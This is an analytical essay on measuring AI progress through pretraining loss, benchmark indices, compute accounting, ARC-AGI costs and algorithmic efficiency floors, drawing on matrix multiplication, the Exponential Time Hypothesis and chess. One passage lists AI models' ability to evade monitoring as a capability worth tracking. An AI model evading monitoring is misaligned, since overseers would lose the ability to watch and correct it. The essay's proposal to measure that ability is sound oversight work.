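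Ivanov's study gives a rough estimate of how much models improve in ways that loss doesn't measure. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and 1 trillion parameters, and fitted an equation that predicts a model's ECI score from its loss and release date. The equation accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. For models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight scores rose by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so scores at a fixed loss rose 52% as fast.

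On these figures, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result would apply to the leading companies, particularly if a limit gave them a reason to put everything into later training. The release date in his equation also stands for every other change over those 18 months, so the 6.9 points do not measure reinforcement learning alone.

Kaplan also objects that companies could respond to a limit by shifting their effort to reinforcement learning, which he thinks might be more dangerous, or by adjusting the training mix or the format of the test to change the published loss. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that assigns zero probability to every token containing the letter Z. Its loss on ordinary text is infinite, but it could be arbitrarily capable. A rule that forbids losses below some level would always allow such a model.

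Kaplan's alternative is to track general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what people worry about, but they lack the main attraction of Pachocki's proposal, a single number with a definite unit. Kaplan also offered to share data with OpenAI and other companies.

### Why loss and the indices disagree

OpenAI's pretraining loss and its benchmark results changed pace in different years. As nostalgebraist pointed out, OpenAI's progress on the public ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while its loss was nearly flat. Its loss began falling quickly in early 2026, but Techkoll reports that neither the ECI nor METR's index, the MCI, shows a change in trend then.

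METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggested a possible reason in a research note on December 5. They think models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens. The ECI and MCI let models write at length before they answer, so a model that gets better at using output tokens can do better on benchmarks with little change in its loss.

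Suppose a problem takes 100 steps and a model has a 1% chance of an error at each one. It will complete every step correctly about 37% of the time. If it learns to notice and fix half of its errors, its success rate rises to about 61%. Pretraining loss would not show this improvement, because it measures how well the model predicts each token given the correct preceding text, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes.

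METR suggests that OpenAI's models improved mostly in their use of long outputs during the years of flat loss, and that better prediction later contributed a larger share of the gains. This is plausible and agrees with Kaplan's examples from 2024 and 2025, but it is less convincing for 2026. The indices would have continued along the same line only if gains from using long outputs slowed at about the same time as gains from pretraining sped up, and the two changes roughly cancelled out. METR offers the explanation only as a possibility and describes the note as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports.

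The disagreement might also come from the scales. Equal falls in loss are equal reductions in prediction error, but a fall from 0.80 to 0.75 need not add as much capability as a fall from 0.95 to 0.90. If each further reduction added less capability, loss could fall faster while the indices kept rising steadily. The ECI is also least reliable at the top of its range, so a change in trend would be hardest to see there.

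Testing models without letting them reason at length would help distinguish these explanations. If METR is right, scores should have risen slowly until 2025 and much faster in 2026, in line with the loss.

### Abilities and compute

Forecasting capability from loss requires knowing in advance what a model with a given loss can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki matched fluent conversation to 0.99 and new mathematics to 0.76 after OpenAI had seen what those models could do. His expectation of "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 is a real forecast, but the term is too vague to check. He could make the forecast much more useful by naming tasks that he expects a model at 0.70 to complete and a model at 0.76 to fail.

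OpenAI's staff have long relied on the connection between loss and intelligence without being able to explain it. In *GPT 4.5*, one of them says that lower loss brings greater intelligence in "intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". Loss seems to be a better guide to capability than model size. Du (2024) notes that small models trained on enough good data can outperform much larger ones, and cites LLaMA-13B, which beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 with less training compute.

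Even on a simple test, however, models with the same loss can get different results. Suppose two models each assign 40% probability to the right answer on a four-option multiple-choice question, so they have the same loss on it. One assigns 20% to each of the three wrong answers and chooses correctly. The other assigns 45% to one wrong answer and chooses that instead. The score depends on how a model distributes probability among the wrong answers, which its loss on the right answer does not measure.

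The published graphs also omit training compute, which matters even more for capability ceilings. OpenAI and Anthropic plotted loss against date, and Raschka asked to see the same plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. Without it, nobody outside the companies can tell whether they found better methods or just used more compute. A company that cut its loss from 0.88 to 0.76 with a hundred times more compute may only have moved along a scaling law it already knew, whereas one that did so with the same compute found a far more efficient way to train.

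Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses, and the graph of loss against time shows almost no progress between them. The graph leaves out training compute, which could change that interpretation. If GPT-5.5 took a tenth of the compute GPT-4.5 did, OpenAI's pretraining became ten times more efficient. If it took the same amount, efficiency by this measure did not improve.

OpenAI's staff said in *GPT 4.5* that, by convention, each whole version number had meant a hundredfold increase in scale, which would make GPT-4.5 about ten times the scale of GPT-4. If so, a tenfold increase lowered the loss from about 0.91 to 0.876. But OpenAI can't have kept the convention, since GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's, and it is unclear whether the hundredfold figure refers to raw compute or includes better algorithms.

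## What counts as the computational cost of a capability

Even if OpenAI published the training compute behind each of its loss figures, researchers would still have to agree on which computation to count. Developers use computation at many stages, from developing a model to running it for users, and published figures usually cover only some of them.

### From first experiment to final answer

Training compute figures normally cover the final run, meaning all the operations that set the released model's parameters. Kaplan's limit of 10^26 FLOP for most of the Claude models released in 2026 is one such figure.

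Researchers also use compute to test ideas in smaller runs, many of which lead nowhere, and large runs sometimes fail too. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, most of it for research and development. For comparison, a training run of 10^26 operations would take about 35 million H100-hours at 40% of the chips' specified speed, or about $105 million at an assumed rent of $3 an hour. Ten such runs would cost less than a quarter of the research bill. Not all of the rest went to experiments, because Anthropic also runs Claude to help its researchers, but final training runs were probably a small part of the total.

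Whether to count the compute used for experiments depends on the question. A forecaster estimating how much compute a known method needs to reach some capability can leave it out, because someone who has the recipe for a model can repeat the final run without repeating the failures. A forecaster estimating how soon somebody will find a better method has to include it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which progress is proportional to (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45. Under this formula, doubling the compute for experiments with the same researchers would speed up progress by about 37%.

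The difference between compute for experiments and compute for final training runs matters for the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI assistance. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers became more productive would have a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share to less than half. Both could be right about the compute they discuss, since compute for experiments can grow much faster than compute for final runs.

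The compute used to generate synthetic data, which is text that one model writes for another to learn from, also counts. A language model performs about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter for each token it writes, and about six for each token it trains on. A model with 500 billion parameters would therefore use about 10^24 FLOP to write a trillion tokens, and a model with 150 billion parameters would use about 9 × 10^23 to learn from them. If the developer generated ten trillion tokens and kept only the best trillion, writing would take about eleven times as much compute as training.

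A small model can also learn by imitating a larger one, a method called distillation. Suppose the larger model took 10^26 FLOP to train and the smaller one took 10^24. Producing the smaller model takes 10^24 FLOP if the larger one already exists, and about a hundred times more if it doesn't. Dividing the larger model's training compute among ten such small models brings the total to about 10^25 FLOP each.

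*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built from a free model of 176 billion parameters. Frieder removed parts of the model, stored much of the rest at three bits per number and used distillation. The system scored 87% on ARC-AGI-2, the successor to Chollet's original puzzles, using four small chips for twelve hours. Those 48 chip-hours don't include the compute that went into the original model.

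Inference is the remaining cost, and the only one that a developer pays again for every answer.

### Exchanging training for inference

Many models answer better if they reason for longer, so developers can often reach the same capability with less training and more inference. When OpenAI introduced its reasoning model o1 in 2024, it published two graphs of accuracy on a mathematics exam, one against training compute and one against inference compute. In both, the points rose in a fairly straight line.

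In Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that many people misread these graphs because the horizontal axis is logarithmic. Suppose a model scores 20% at a cost of $1 per question, 50% at $10 and 80% at $100. On a logarithmic axis the three points form a straight line, although the first gain of 30 points costs an extra $9 and the second an extra $90. On an ordinary axis the line would flatten as the cost rose.

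Brute force typically needs exponentially more compute for steady gains. Ord compares o1 with *Large Language Monkeys*, which ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best solution. Its results also rose in nearly straight lines between about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes of its graphs, so they were poor evidence either way.

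A method that moves the whole line to the left cuts the compute needed for every score by the same proportion, such as two thirds. Ord would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau. His example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs ignore moves that cannot affect their choice. At best it halves the exponent, so a search of 10^12 positions shrinks to about 10^6, and the saving grows with the size of the search.

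It is uncertain how much inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute. Estimates by the researcher Andy Jones and by Epoch AI suggest that matching the benefit of 100 times more training compute takes roughly 1,000 times more inference compute. At that rate, a model with a tenth of the training compute would need about 30 times more inference compute to match the original.

Two hypothetical models are equally accurate on a set of questions. The larger has 500 billion parameters, took 10^26 FLOP to train and uses 1,000 tokens per question, which takes about 10^15 FLOP. The smaller has 150 billion parameters and took 10^25 FLOP to train, but it reasons for 100,000 tokens per question, which takes about 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

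| Questions answered | Larger model, total FLOP | Smaller model, total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| 1 billion | 1.01 × 10^26 | 4.0 × 10^25 |
| 3.1 billion | 1.03 × 10^26 | 1.03 × 10^26 |
| 100 billion | 2.0 × 10^26 | 3.0 × 10^27 |

The smaller model needs a tenth as much total compute as the larger one for a laboratory with a million questions, but fifteen times as much for a company with 100 billion. It would look ten times as efficient as the larger model on a graph of accuracy against training compute, but only a thirtieth as efficient on a graph of accuracy against inference compute. The compute needed for this level of accuracy is therefore a set of combinations of training and inference compute, and these models are only two of them.

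The exchange also has limits. Repeated attempts help most when a program can check each one with little computation. If a model never learned the date of an obscure treaty, reasoning for longer is unlikely to produce it.

Some systems don't separate training compute from inference compute. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small model from scratch during the test, using the example grids of the puzzles it had to solve. Training took an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The 67 cents covered both learning and answering, so it would be equally reasonable to count the whole amount as training or as inference.

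### ARC-AGI scores, setups and prices

The ARC-AGI benchmarks are a good test of these distinctions because ARC Prize, the foundation that runs them, publishes costs as well as scores. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task, because ARC Prize considers solving problems with few resources to be part of intelligence. Chollet's original formula, by contrast, did not count computation.

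OpenAI's o3 scored 88% on the first ARC-AGI benchmark, compared with 32% for o1. But Ord points out that this version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 system, and cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 on the benchmark. Because the company never tested the two models at the same cost, nobody could tell how much of the gain came from a better model.

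Ord expected AI to take about five years to match that score at a human price, but it took less than two. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the year's ARC-AGI-2 contest scored 91.25%. ARC Prize gives the contest's compute budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. These puzzles are harder than the ones o3 solved. Vakde's model scored 44% on the earlier set and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. The contestants built their systems for this kind of puzzle, so the cost of other kinds of reasoning may not have fallen as far.

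People can also do some of the work in advance. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger describe a program with no neural network that scored 13.33% on ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles for $0.000035 a task. They wrote its pattern-matchers themselves, based on the kinds of basic knowledge the puzzles assume. The price covers 30 seconds of processor time but not the human thought that went into the pattern-matchers.

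ARC-AGI-3, which came out in March 2026, replaces the static grids with small games that have no instructions, so a system has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. Faisal reports that in the contest results of December 4, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup and 70.3% with the standard one, while Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5% and 49.8%.

In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The adapted setup keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game with these features turned on, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

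Faisal gives no costs for the GPT-6.2 results, but ARC Prize tested the model's predecessor in September and reports the costs in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These are totals for the whole test, not costs per task.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% for $48,090 | 98.4% for $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% for $40,705 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% for $37,317 | 98.4% for $18,147 |
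| Maximum | 62.7% for $26,098 | 98.6% for $17,332 |

At high effort, the adapted setup raised the score by 45 points and cut the cost by more than half, without any change to the model. Constantin (2026) goes too far in crediting the software in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, because even the 62.7% was a record for the standard setup. The standard setup is fairer for comparing companies, and the adapted one is better for finding out what Astra can do. Neither measures the model alone, because every score depends on both the model and the harness.

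The costs also move in the opposite direction from those on Ord's graphs. Astra became cheaper as OpenAI's effort setting went up. It thought more before each move but finished the games in fewer moves, so it made fewer calls to the model and used less computation overall. In a game of this kind, the cost depends partly on how capable the system is, so a researcher can't treat it as a budget fixed in advance.

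A forecaster who sees "100% on ARC-AGI-3" without the cost and the setup learns only that some combination of model and software can win every game. The forecaster can't tell whether the same result would be possible for a tenth of the money, or whether a rival model would do as well with the same setup. ARC Prize's leaderboard shows only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, according to its notes, and every run in the table cost more than that.

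ARC Prize also counts moves, and by that measure Astra beat the median human tester on 96% of levels. This count leaves out the computation used to choose each move, so a player who thinks for an hour before each one could still do well.

### What outsiders know about training compute

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders have to estimate it from prices, chip supplies and the speed of the models. These estimates are uncertain. For example, in a LessWrong reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov said he had guessed that the first of Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10^26 operations on hardware equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. After Anthropic's statement, he halved his hardware estimate and cut his estimate of the parameters active for each token from 650 billion to 450 billion.

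Kaplan wrote that public estimates had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, made the same point, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish said that much of the recent gain in capability came from better algorithms, and that a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP could miss powerful models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, but he can't check because they don't publish their figures either.

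The disclosure gives an upper limit for "most" models, but no figure for any one of them. Nesov notes that the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded that limit. He also speculates that Claude Opus 4.8 was partly distilled from Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8's own training compute would leave out much of the computation its abilities depended on. The clarification that backslashN relayed covers reinforcement learning but doesn't mention larger models used as teachers.

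Anthropic has published a little about how it divides its compute, which is one of three measures of its pace of development in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. In the week of July 13–20, safety work took about 6% of its research compute and research by AI took about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Downing reports an estimate that serving customers took less than a third of the total compute bill for the first half of the year. None of these figures separates final training runs from experiments.

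Outsiders can see companies' total resources more clearly. Epoch AI estimates how much computing power five leading developers use, including chips they rent from other companies. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Epoch researcher Josh You estimates Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But outsiders can't work out what any one model cost from a company's total.

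Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every job it runs, with the chip type, chip-hours, model and purpose, and publish a summary. They want to verify a slowdown in AI development, but the same log would let an auditor add up the compute used for the experiments, synthetic data and teacher models behind a given system. Companies would probably resist publishing that much detail. When Anthropic redacted METR's assessment, it said it was removing information that could speed up other developers, and an efficient training recipe could speed them up too.

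### FLOP, money and energy

FLOP is the best of the three units for comparing algorithms, because the number of operations stays the same when chips get cheaper. But Nesov notes that older Nvidia chips perform 8-bit operations about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and that the ratio on the new Rubin chips is 4.4. One run of 10^26 FLOP can therefore take several times as much chip time as another, and Anthropic doesn't specify the type of operation in its figure. FLOP also leaves out the time chips spend waiting for data, so a method that halves the operations but leaves the chips idle half the time doesn't reduce the cost of renting them.

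Measuring cost in money includes the waiting and can put chips, electricity and staff on one scale, but prices depend on the market. GPT-6.2 Sol matches the older GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Much of the difference comes from the price per token, which is a fifth of the older model's. OpenAI may have found a way to use less computation or accepted a smaller profit, and we can't tell which from the price alone. ARC Prize has the same problem because it has based some of its cost estimates on developers' prices. Money is therefore a poor unit for comparing companies with different profit margins, or the same company in different years.

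Measuring energy use allows comparisons with physical limits and with the human brain, which doesn't perform floating-point operations. But energy use also falls when hardware improves, so a hardware improvement can be mistaken for an algorithmic one. At 10^13 FLOP per joule, a run of 10^26 FLOP uses about 2.8 million kilowatt-hours. On chips a tenth as efficient, the same run would use about 28 million.

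The choice of unit can decide whether an improvement counts as algorithmic. Suppose researchers learn to train a model with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, with no loss of quality and the same number of operations. On older Nvidia chips the run would take about half as long, so it would cost about half as much money and use less energy. But measured in FLOP, the new method would be no more efficient.

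## What a full curve of algorithmic efficiency would require

Once researchers agree which computation to count, they can ask how little of it a capability needs. The answer depends on whether they consider only known algorithms or all possible ones. A capability ceiling depends on all possible algorithms, but measurements cover only the known ones.

### The efficiency curve and the efficiency floor

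Let C_t(k) be the least compute with which any algorithm known at date t can reach capability level k or higher. The efficiency curve for that date plots C_t(k) for every k. The efficiency floor, C*(k), is the least compute with which any possible algorithm, discovered or not, could reach that level. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) in effect defines algorithmic efficiency as 1/C_t(k), counting only training compute.

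As long as nobody forgets an algorithm, C_t(k) can't rise, because each discovery only adds an option. It can't fall below C*(k) either, because every known algorithm is also a possible one, but it may stop falling well before it reaches C*(k). The table shows an invented example, in FLOP.

| Level k | C_t(k) in 2024 | C_t(k) in 2026 | C*(k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^22 | 10^21 | 10^20 |
| 2 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10^21 |
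| 3 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^22 |
| 4 | none known | 10^27 | 10^24 |
| 5 | none known | none known | 10^30 |

The table can also be read backwards to find the highest level developers can reach with a given amount of compute. With 10^25 FLOP, they could reach level 2 in 2024 and level 3 in 2026. The ceiling for that amount of compute is level 4, the highest k for which C*(k) is at most 10^25 FLOP.

Researchers in this invented world could measure the 2024 and 2026 columns but not the last one. If C* were instead equal to the 2026 column at levels 1 to 4, all their measurements would be the same, but the ceiling for 10^25 FLOP would be level 3. Past progress shows that the floor is no higher than the best result so far, but not how much lower it might be.

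The definition also has to limit what an algorithm may contain before it starts. A program that simply printed the parameters of a trained 500-billion-parameter model would need only around 10^12 operations, even if training that model had taken 10^26. If such programs counted, the minimum compute for training would be close to zero for every capability that some model could have. One remedy is to limit the length of the training program and specify the data it may learn from.

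### Matrix multiplication

For a few mathematical tasks, people agree on what the task is, how to measure the computation it takes, and now the floor. The best example is multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. The level k is n, the number of rows in each of the two square matrices, and the computation is measured by the number of arithmetic operations.

The product of two n-by-n matrices has n² entries, and the standard method uses n multiplications for each, or n³ in total. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. The method also works when the four entries are blocks of a larger matrix. Each doubling of n then multiplies the work by 7 instead of 8, so the work grows as n to the power log₂ 7, or about n^2.81.

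Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, defines the exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, as the greatest lower bound of the powers that algorithms can achieve in this way. By the 2020s the best known upper bound on ω was about 2.37, and progress had almost stopped. Dupont, Eisenberger and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve*, report that all the improvements of the past 40 years had relied on one technique, the laser method. The bound fell from 2.371866 in 2023 to 2.371552 in 2024 and 2.371339 in 2025. In August 2026 Dupont and colleagues lowered it to 2.371177, using an optimisation with about 7 million adjustable parameters, up from 25,000 in the previous one.

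OpenAI then reached 2.258 in late September and 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2. On November 24 it proved that no algorithm can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces this history.

A forecaster who extended the trend from 2023 to August 2026 would have expected the exponent to take more than 500 years to reach 2.25. The trend was that flat because the laser method had plateaued. Experts' expectations about the floor were no better a guide. Many expected ω to be 2, the lowest value possible, since any method has to produce all n² entries. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions about ω were based on a sense of how the world should be.

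OpenAI's first proof of the 9/4 upper limit did not construct the algorithm. Pass built one explicitly, as did Shpilka (2026), in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. Pass starts with a way to obtain c + 2 products of polynomials from only c multiplications, by making the polynomials slightly longer and putting an extra result in positions that would otherwise be empty. Repeating the trick in many variables gives any exponent above

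(3/2) × log(1 + 3/(c − 1)) / log(1 + 2/c).

With c = 10 this is 2.367, which is better than the laser method. With c = 100 it is 2.261. As c grows, the ratio of the logarithms approaches 3/2, so the expression approaches 9/4.

Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam showed that this kind of argument can't go below 9/4, but a different kind still might have. The November proof rules that out by contradiction. It assumes that some algorithm beats 9/4 by a fixed margin. That algorithm could be used to repeatedly compress a network of small calculations that tests whether all the words in a list are different. A separate theorem sets the minimum resources these networks need, and enough rounds of compression would bring the network below that minimum, so no such algorithm can exist.

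### What an exponent leaves out

An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices get larger, but not how many operations are needed at any particular size. Suppose that for matrices with n rows, one method takes n^2.81 operations and another takes a million times n^2.25. The second would take fewer operations only for matrices with more than about 50 billion rows. Pass calls the explicit algorithm "galactic" because its constant factor is enormous, and Maier expects no change to practical computing.

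A fixed-compute ceiling depends on costs at real sizes, so a bound for each n is more useful here than an exponent. OpenAI's paper gives one. Two n-by-n matrices require at least n^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are free. The computer check of the proof covers the exponent but not this constant. For n = 1,024, the figures are:

| | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Standard method | 1.07 billion |
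| Strassen's method, repeated ten times | 282 million |
| OpenAI's lower bound | 3.0 million |

The true minimum is between the lower bound and the best practical method, a gap of about 95 times for Strassen's method. For matrices with fewer than about 625 rows, an older bound by Markus Bläser, roughly 2.5n², is the stronger of the two lower bounds. Even the 3-by-3 case had not been fully solved when Quanta Magazine (2024) covered the subject. So even if the exponent of C* were known exactly, C* could still be uncertain by a large factor at the sizes people use.

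### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Most lower bounds in computer science are conjectures. One of the most important concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem in which each variable is true or false and each clause lists three conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or D is true". The task is to find out whether any choice of values satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2^n choices, so trying them all takes exponential time.

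In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It holds that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. Better algorithms might reduce the exponent, but none could remove the exponential growth. Researchers have used ETH to derive hundreds, perhaps thousands, of other lower bounds.

OpenAI refuted it in October 2026, and Anthropic published its own refutation soon afterwards. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new running time as 2 to a power of order

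n × log log n / √(log n),

times a factor that grows much more slowly. The fraction that multiplies n shrinks towards zero, which ETH had ruled out, but it shrinks very slowly. With base-2 logarithms and no hidden constant, it is 1 when n is 2^16, 0.5 when n is 2^256 and still 0.31 when n is 2^1024.

The hidden constants make these algorithms much less useful in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculates that the algorithm with OpenAI's best bound is just an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, looks for the size at which Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best older ones. For counting the solutions of formulas with as many clauses as variables, improvements to the method lowered this size from about 2^33858 clauses to about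 2^420, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Majdoddin also proves that, under a simplified count of the computation required, no algorithm in a class that includes Anthropic's can help with general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables.

The refutation therefore disproved a conjecture about C* without changing C_t at any problem size a computer could handle. As with matrix multiplication, a result about the limit of very large problems need not affect what can be computed on a finite budget. But ETH also shows that failure to find an algorithm can be weak evidence that none exists. Researchers looked for an algorithm of this kind for 27 years without finding one, which supported the conjecture even though it was false.

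Some bounds derived from ETH may still be true, because a false assumption can lead to true conclusions. The new algorithm also doesn't help with some other hard problems. Computational Complexity notes that the best methods for the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through n cities, still take roughly 2^n steps. Translating the problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables for the new algorithm to be useful.

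In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, a weaker conjecture from 1990. It allows the exponent to grow slightly more slowly than the formula's length L, but not as slowly as L^0.99 or any other fixed power below 1. The new algorithms are consistent with it, and many of the old lower bounds survive with slightly smaller exponents. The hypothesis is a reasonable replacement but unproved, and Brunner and colleagues discuss which weaker hypotheses could replace it if it fails.

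### Chess

Chess is closer to the situation in AI. Researchers can measure both playing strength and computation, so they can plot C_t, but nobody knows C*.

The usual measure of strength is the Elo rating, calculated from game results. A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score per game of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 200 points gives about 76%, and 400 gives about 91%. Human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020).

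Testers can distinguish the effect of better programs from that of faster computers by running different programs on the same machine. The Swedish Chess Computer Association has long done this for its rating list, as AI Impacts describes. Testers can also slow a modern program down until it plays only as well as an old one. *Measuring hardware overhang* uses this approach to compare the program Stockfish with IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's Elo level on an ordinary PC processor from 1994.

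A follow-up, *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, gives two points on the curve for one version of Stockfish. The engine's rating is about 3,400 at tournament speed and about 3,000 with the computing power of a 1997 PC. Better algorithms cut the compute needed to play at the level of the 1997 champion by a factor of 100 to 1,000, equivalent to about ten years of hardware progress.

Another test is to give the old program extra time. A post in the forum thread *The future of computer chess* describes a match between Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, and a 2020 version of Stockfish on the same hardware. Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think and still lost heavily. This suggests a gain of more than a thousandfold at that level, though the match didn't show how much more. Another participant objected that some of the progress came from programs that exploit larger memories,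 which thinking time doesn't measure.

The two tests compare the programs at different levels of strength, so they may give different answers. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* uses the old-program test, whereas an earlier post slowed down a new program. The best algorithm can also change with the amount of compute available. *Measuring hardware overhang* finds that neural-network chess programs lose more strength on slow hardware than classical ones do. At each level of strength, C_t is set by the program that needs the least compute, so the curve can combine pieces from several algorithms.

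*Measuring hardware overhang* predicts that future algorithms will probably use today's hardware 100 to 1,000 times more efficiently. Past gains of that size show that the old programs used far more compute than the minimum needed, but not that the new ones do, so the prediction needs other support.

Chess has a definite top level because the game is finite, which means a perfect strategy exists. In principle, a computer could find one by working backwards from every possible final position. This puts an upper limit on the computation needed for perfect play, but the limit is enormous, and there may be a method that needs far less. Nobody knows the Elo rating of a perfect player, which would depend on how often its opponents managed to draw. A forecaster can therefore be certain that chess has a ceiling without knowing how far above current programs it is or how much computation it would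 take to reach.

### A stable scale and a complete count of costs

A curve for general intelligence needs at least an ordinal scale on which level k means the same thing in 2019, 2026 and 2035. Otherwise, a fall in the compute needed for level k could mean only that level k had become easier.

Even this is difficult over a long period, because tests saturate and their questions leak into training data. It is harder still above the level of existing systems. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* asks what tasks a future system should be able to do if it is better than today's by twice the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Until someone can answer, we can't say which abilities the top of the curve represents. A researcher could avoid a single scale by drawing separate curves for programming, translation and other skills. This is feasible today for levels that models have reached and tests can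 distinguish, but none of these would be a curve for general intelligence.

C_t has to include everything that goes into reaching level k. The mix of training and reasoning that minimizes C_t depends on how many questions the system will answer, so C_t needs a stated workload as well as a level, or a separate curve for each workload.

Companies could provide this information from their own records, but they keep it secret. Cunningham and colleagues list data that they think companies could measure and share, including the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency inside each company and the shares of research spending that go to staff, data, experiments and the use of AI in research.

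### Repeating old methods at several sizes

A comparison at one size can mislead when an improvement is scale-dependent, meaning its benefit grows with the size of the training run. Suppose an old method reaches three capability levels with 10^20, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOP, and a new one reaches them with 5 × 10^19, 10^21 and 10^23. The new method is 2 times as efficient at the lowest level, 10 times at the next and 100 times at the highest. A researcher who could afford only the smallest runs would report a twofold gain and miss the larger ones.

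Cunningham and colleagues cite a 700-fold fall from 2019 to 2026 in the training needed to match GPT-2's pretraining loss, and add that a fuller account would consider scale and the model's other capabilities. The figure covers only one low level of performance. Measuring the gain at a current model's level would require training with 2019 methods at a very large scale, and those methods might never reach that level, however much training was done.

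Such experiments are possible, but cost limits their scale. At the rental price assumed earlier, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million, and one of 10^27 about $1 billion. A leading company could afford several runs at the smaller size, but it has little commercial reason to spend that much on methods it has abandoned. Academic researchers have more reason to run these experiments but far less money. Researchers will therefore most likely measure the curve well at small scales and have to guess its shape at large ones.

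### Separating data from algorithms

Developers also improve their training data by removing poor text or having larger models write better examples. If a company changes its data and its algorithm together, not all of the compute it saves counts as algorithmic progress. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to train both the old and new algorithms on both the old and new datasets. In this invented example, the numbers are the compute needed to reach one fixed level, in units of 10^22 FLOP.

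| | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Old algorithm | 100 | 40 |
| New algorithm | 25 | 5 |

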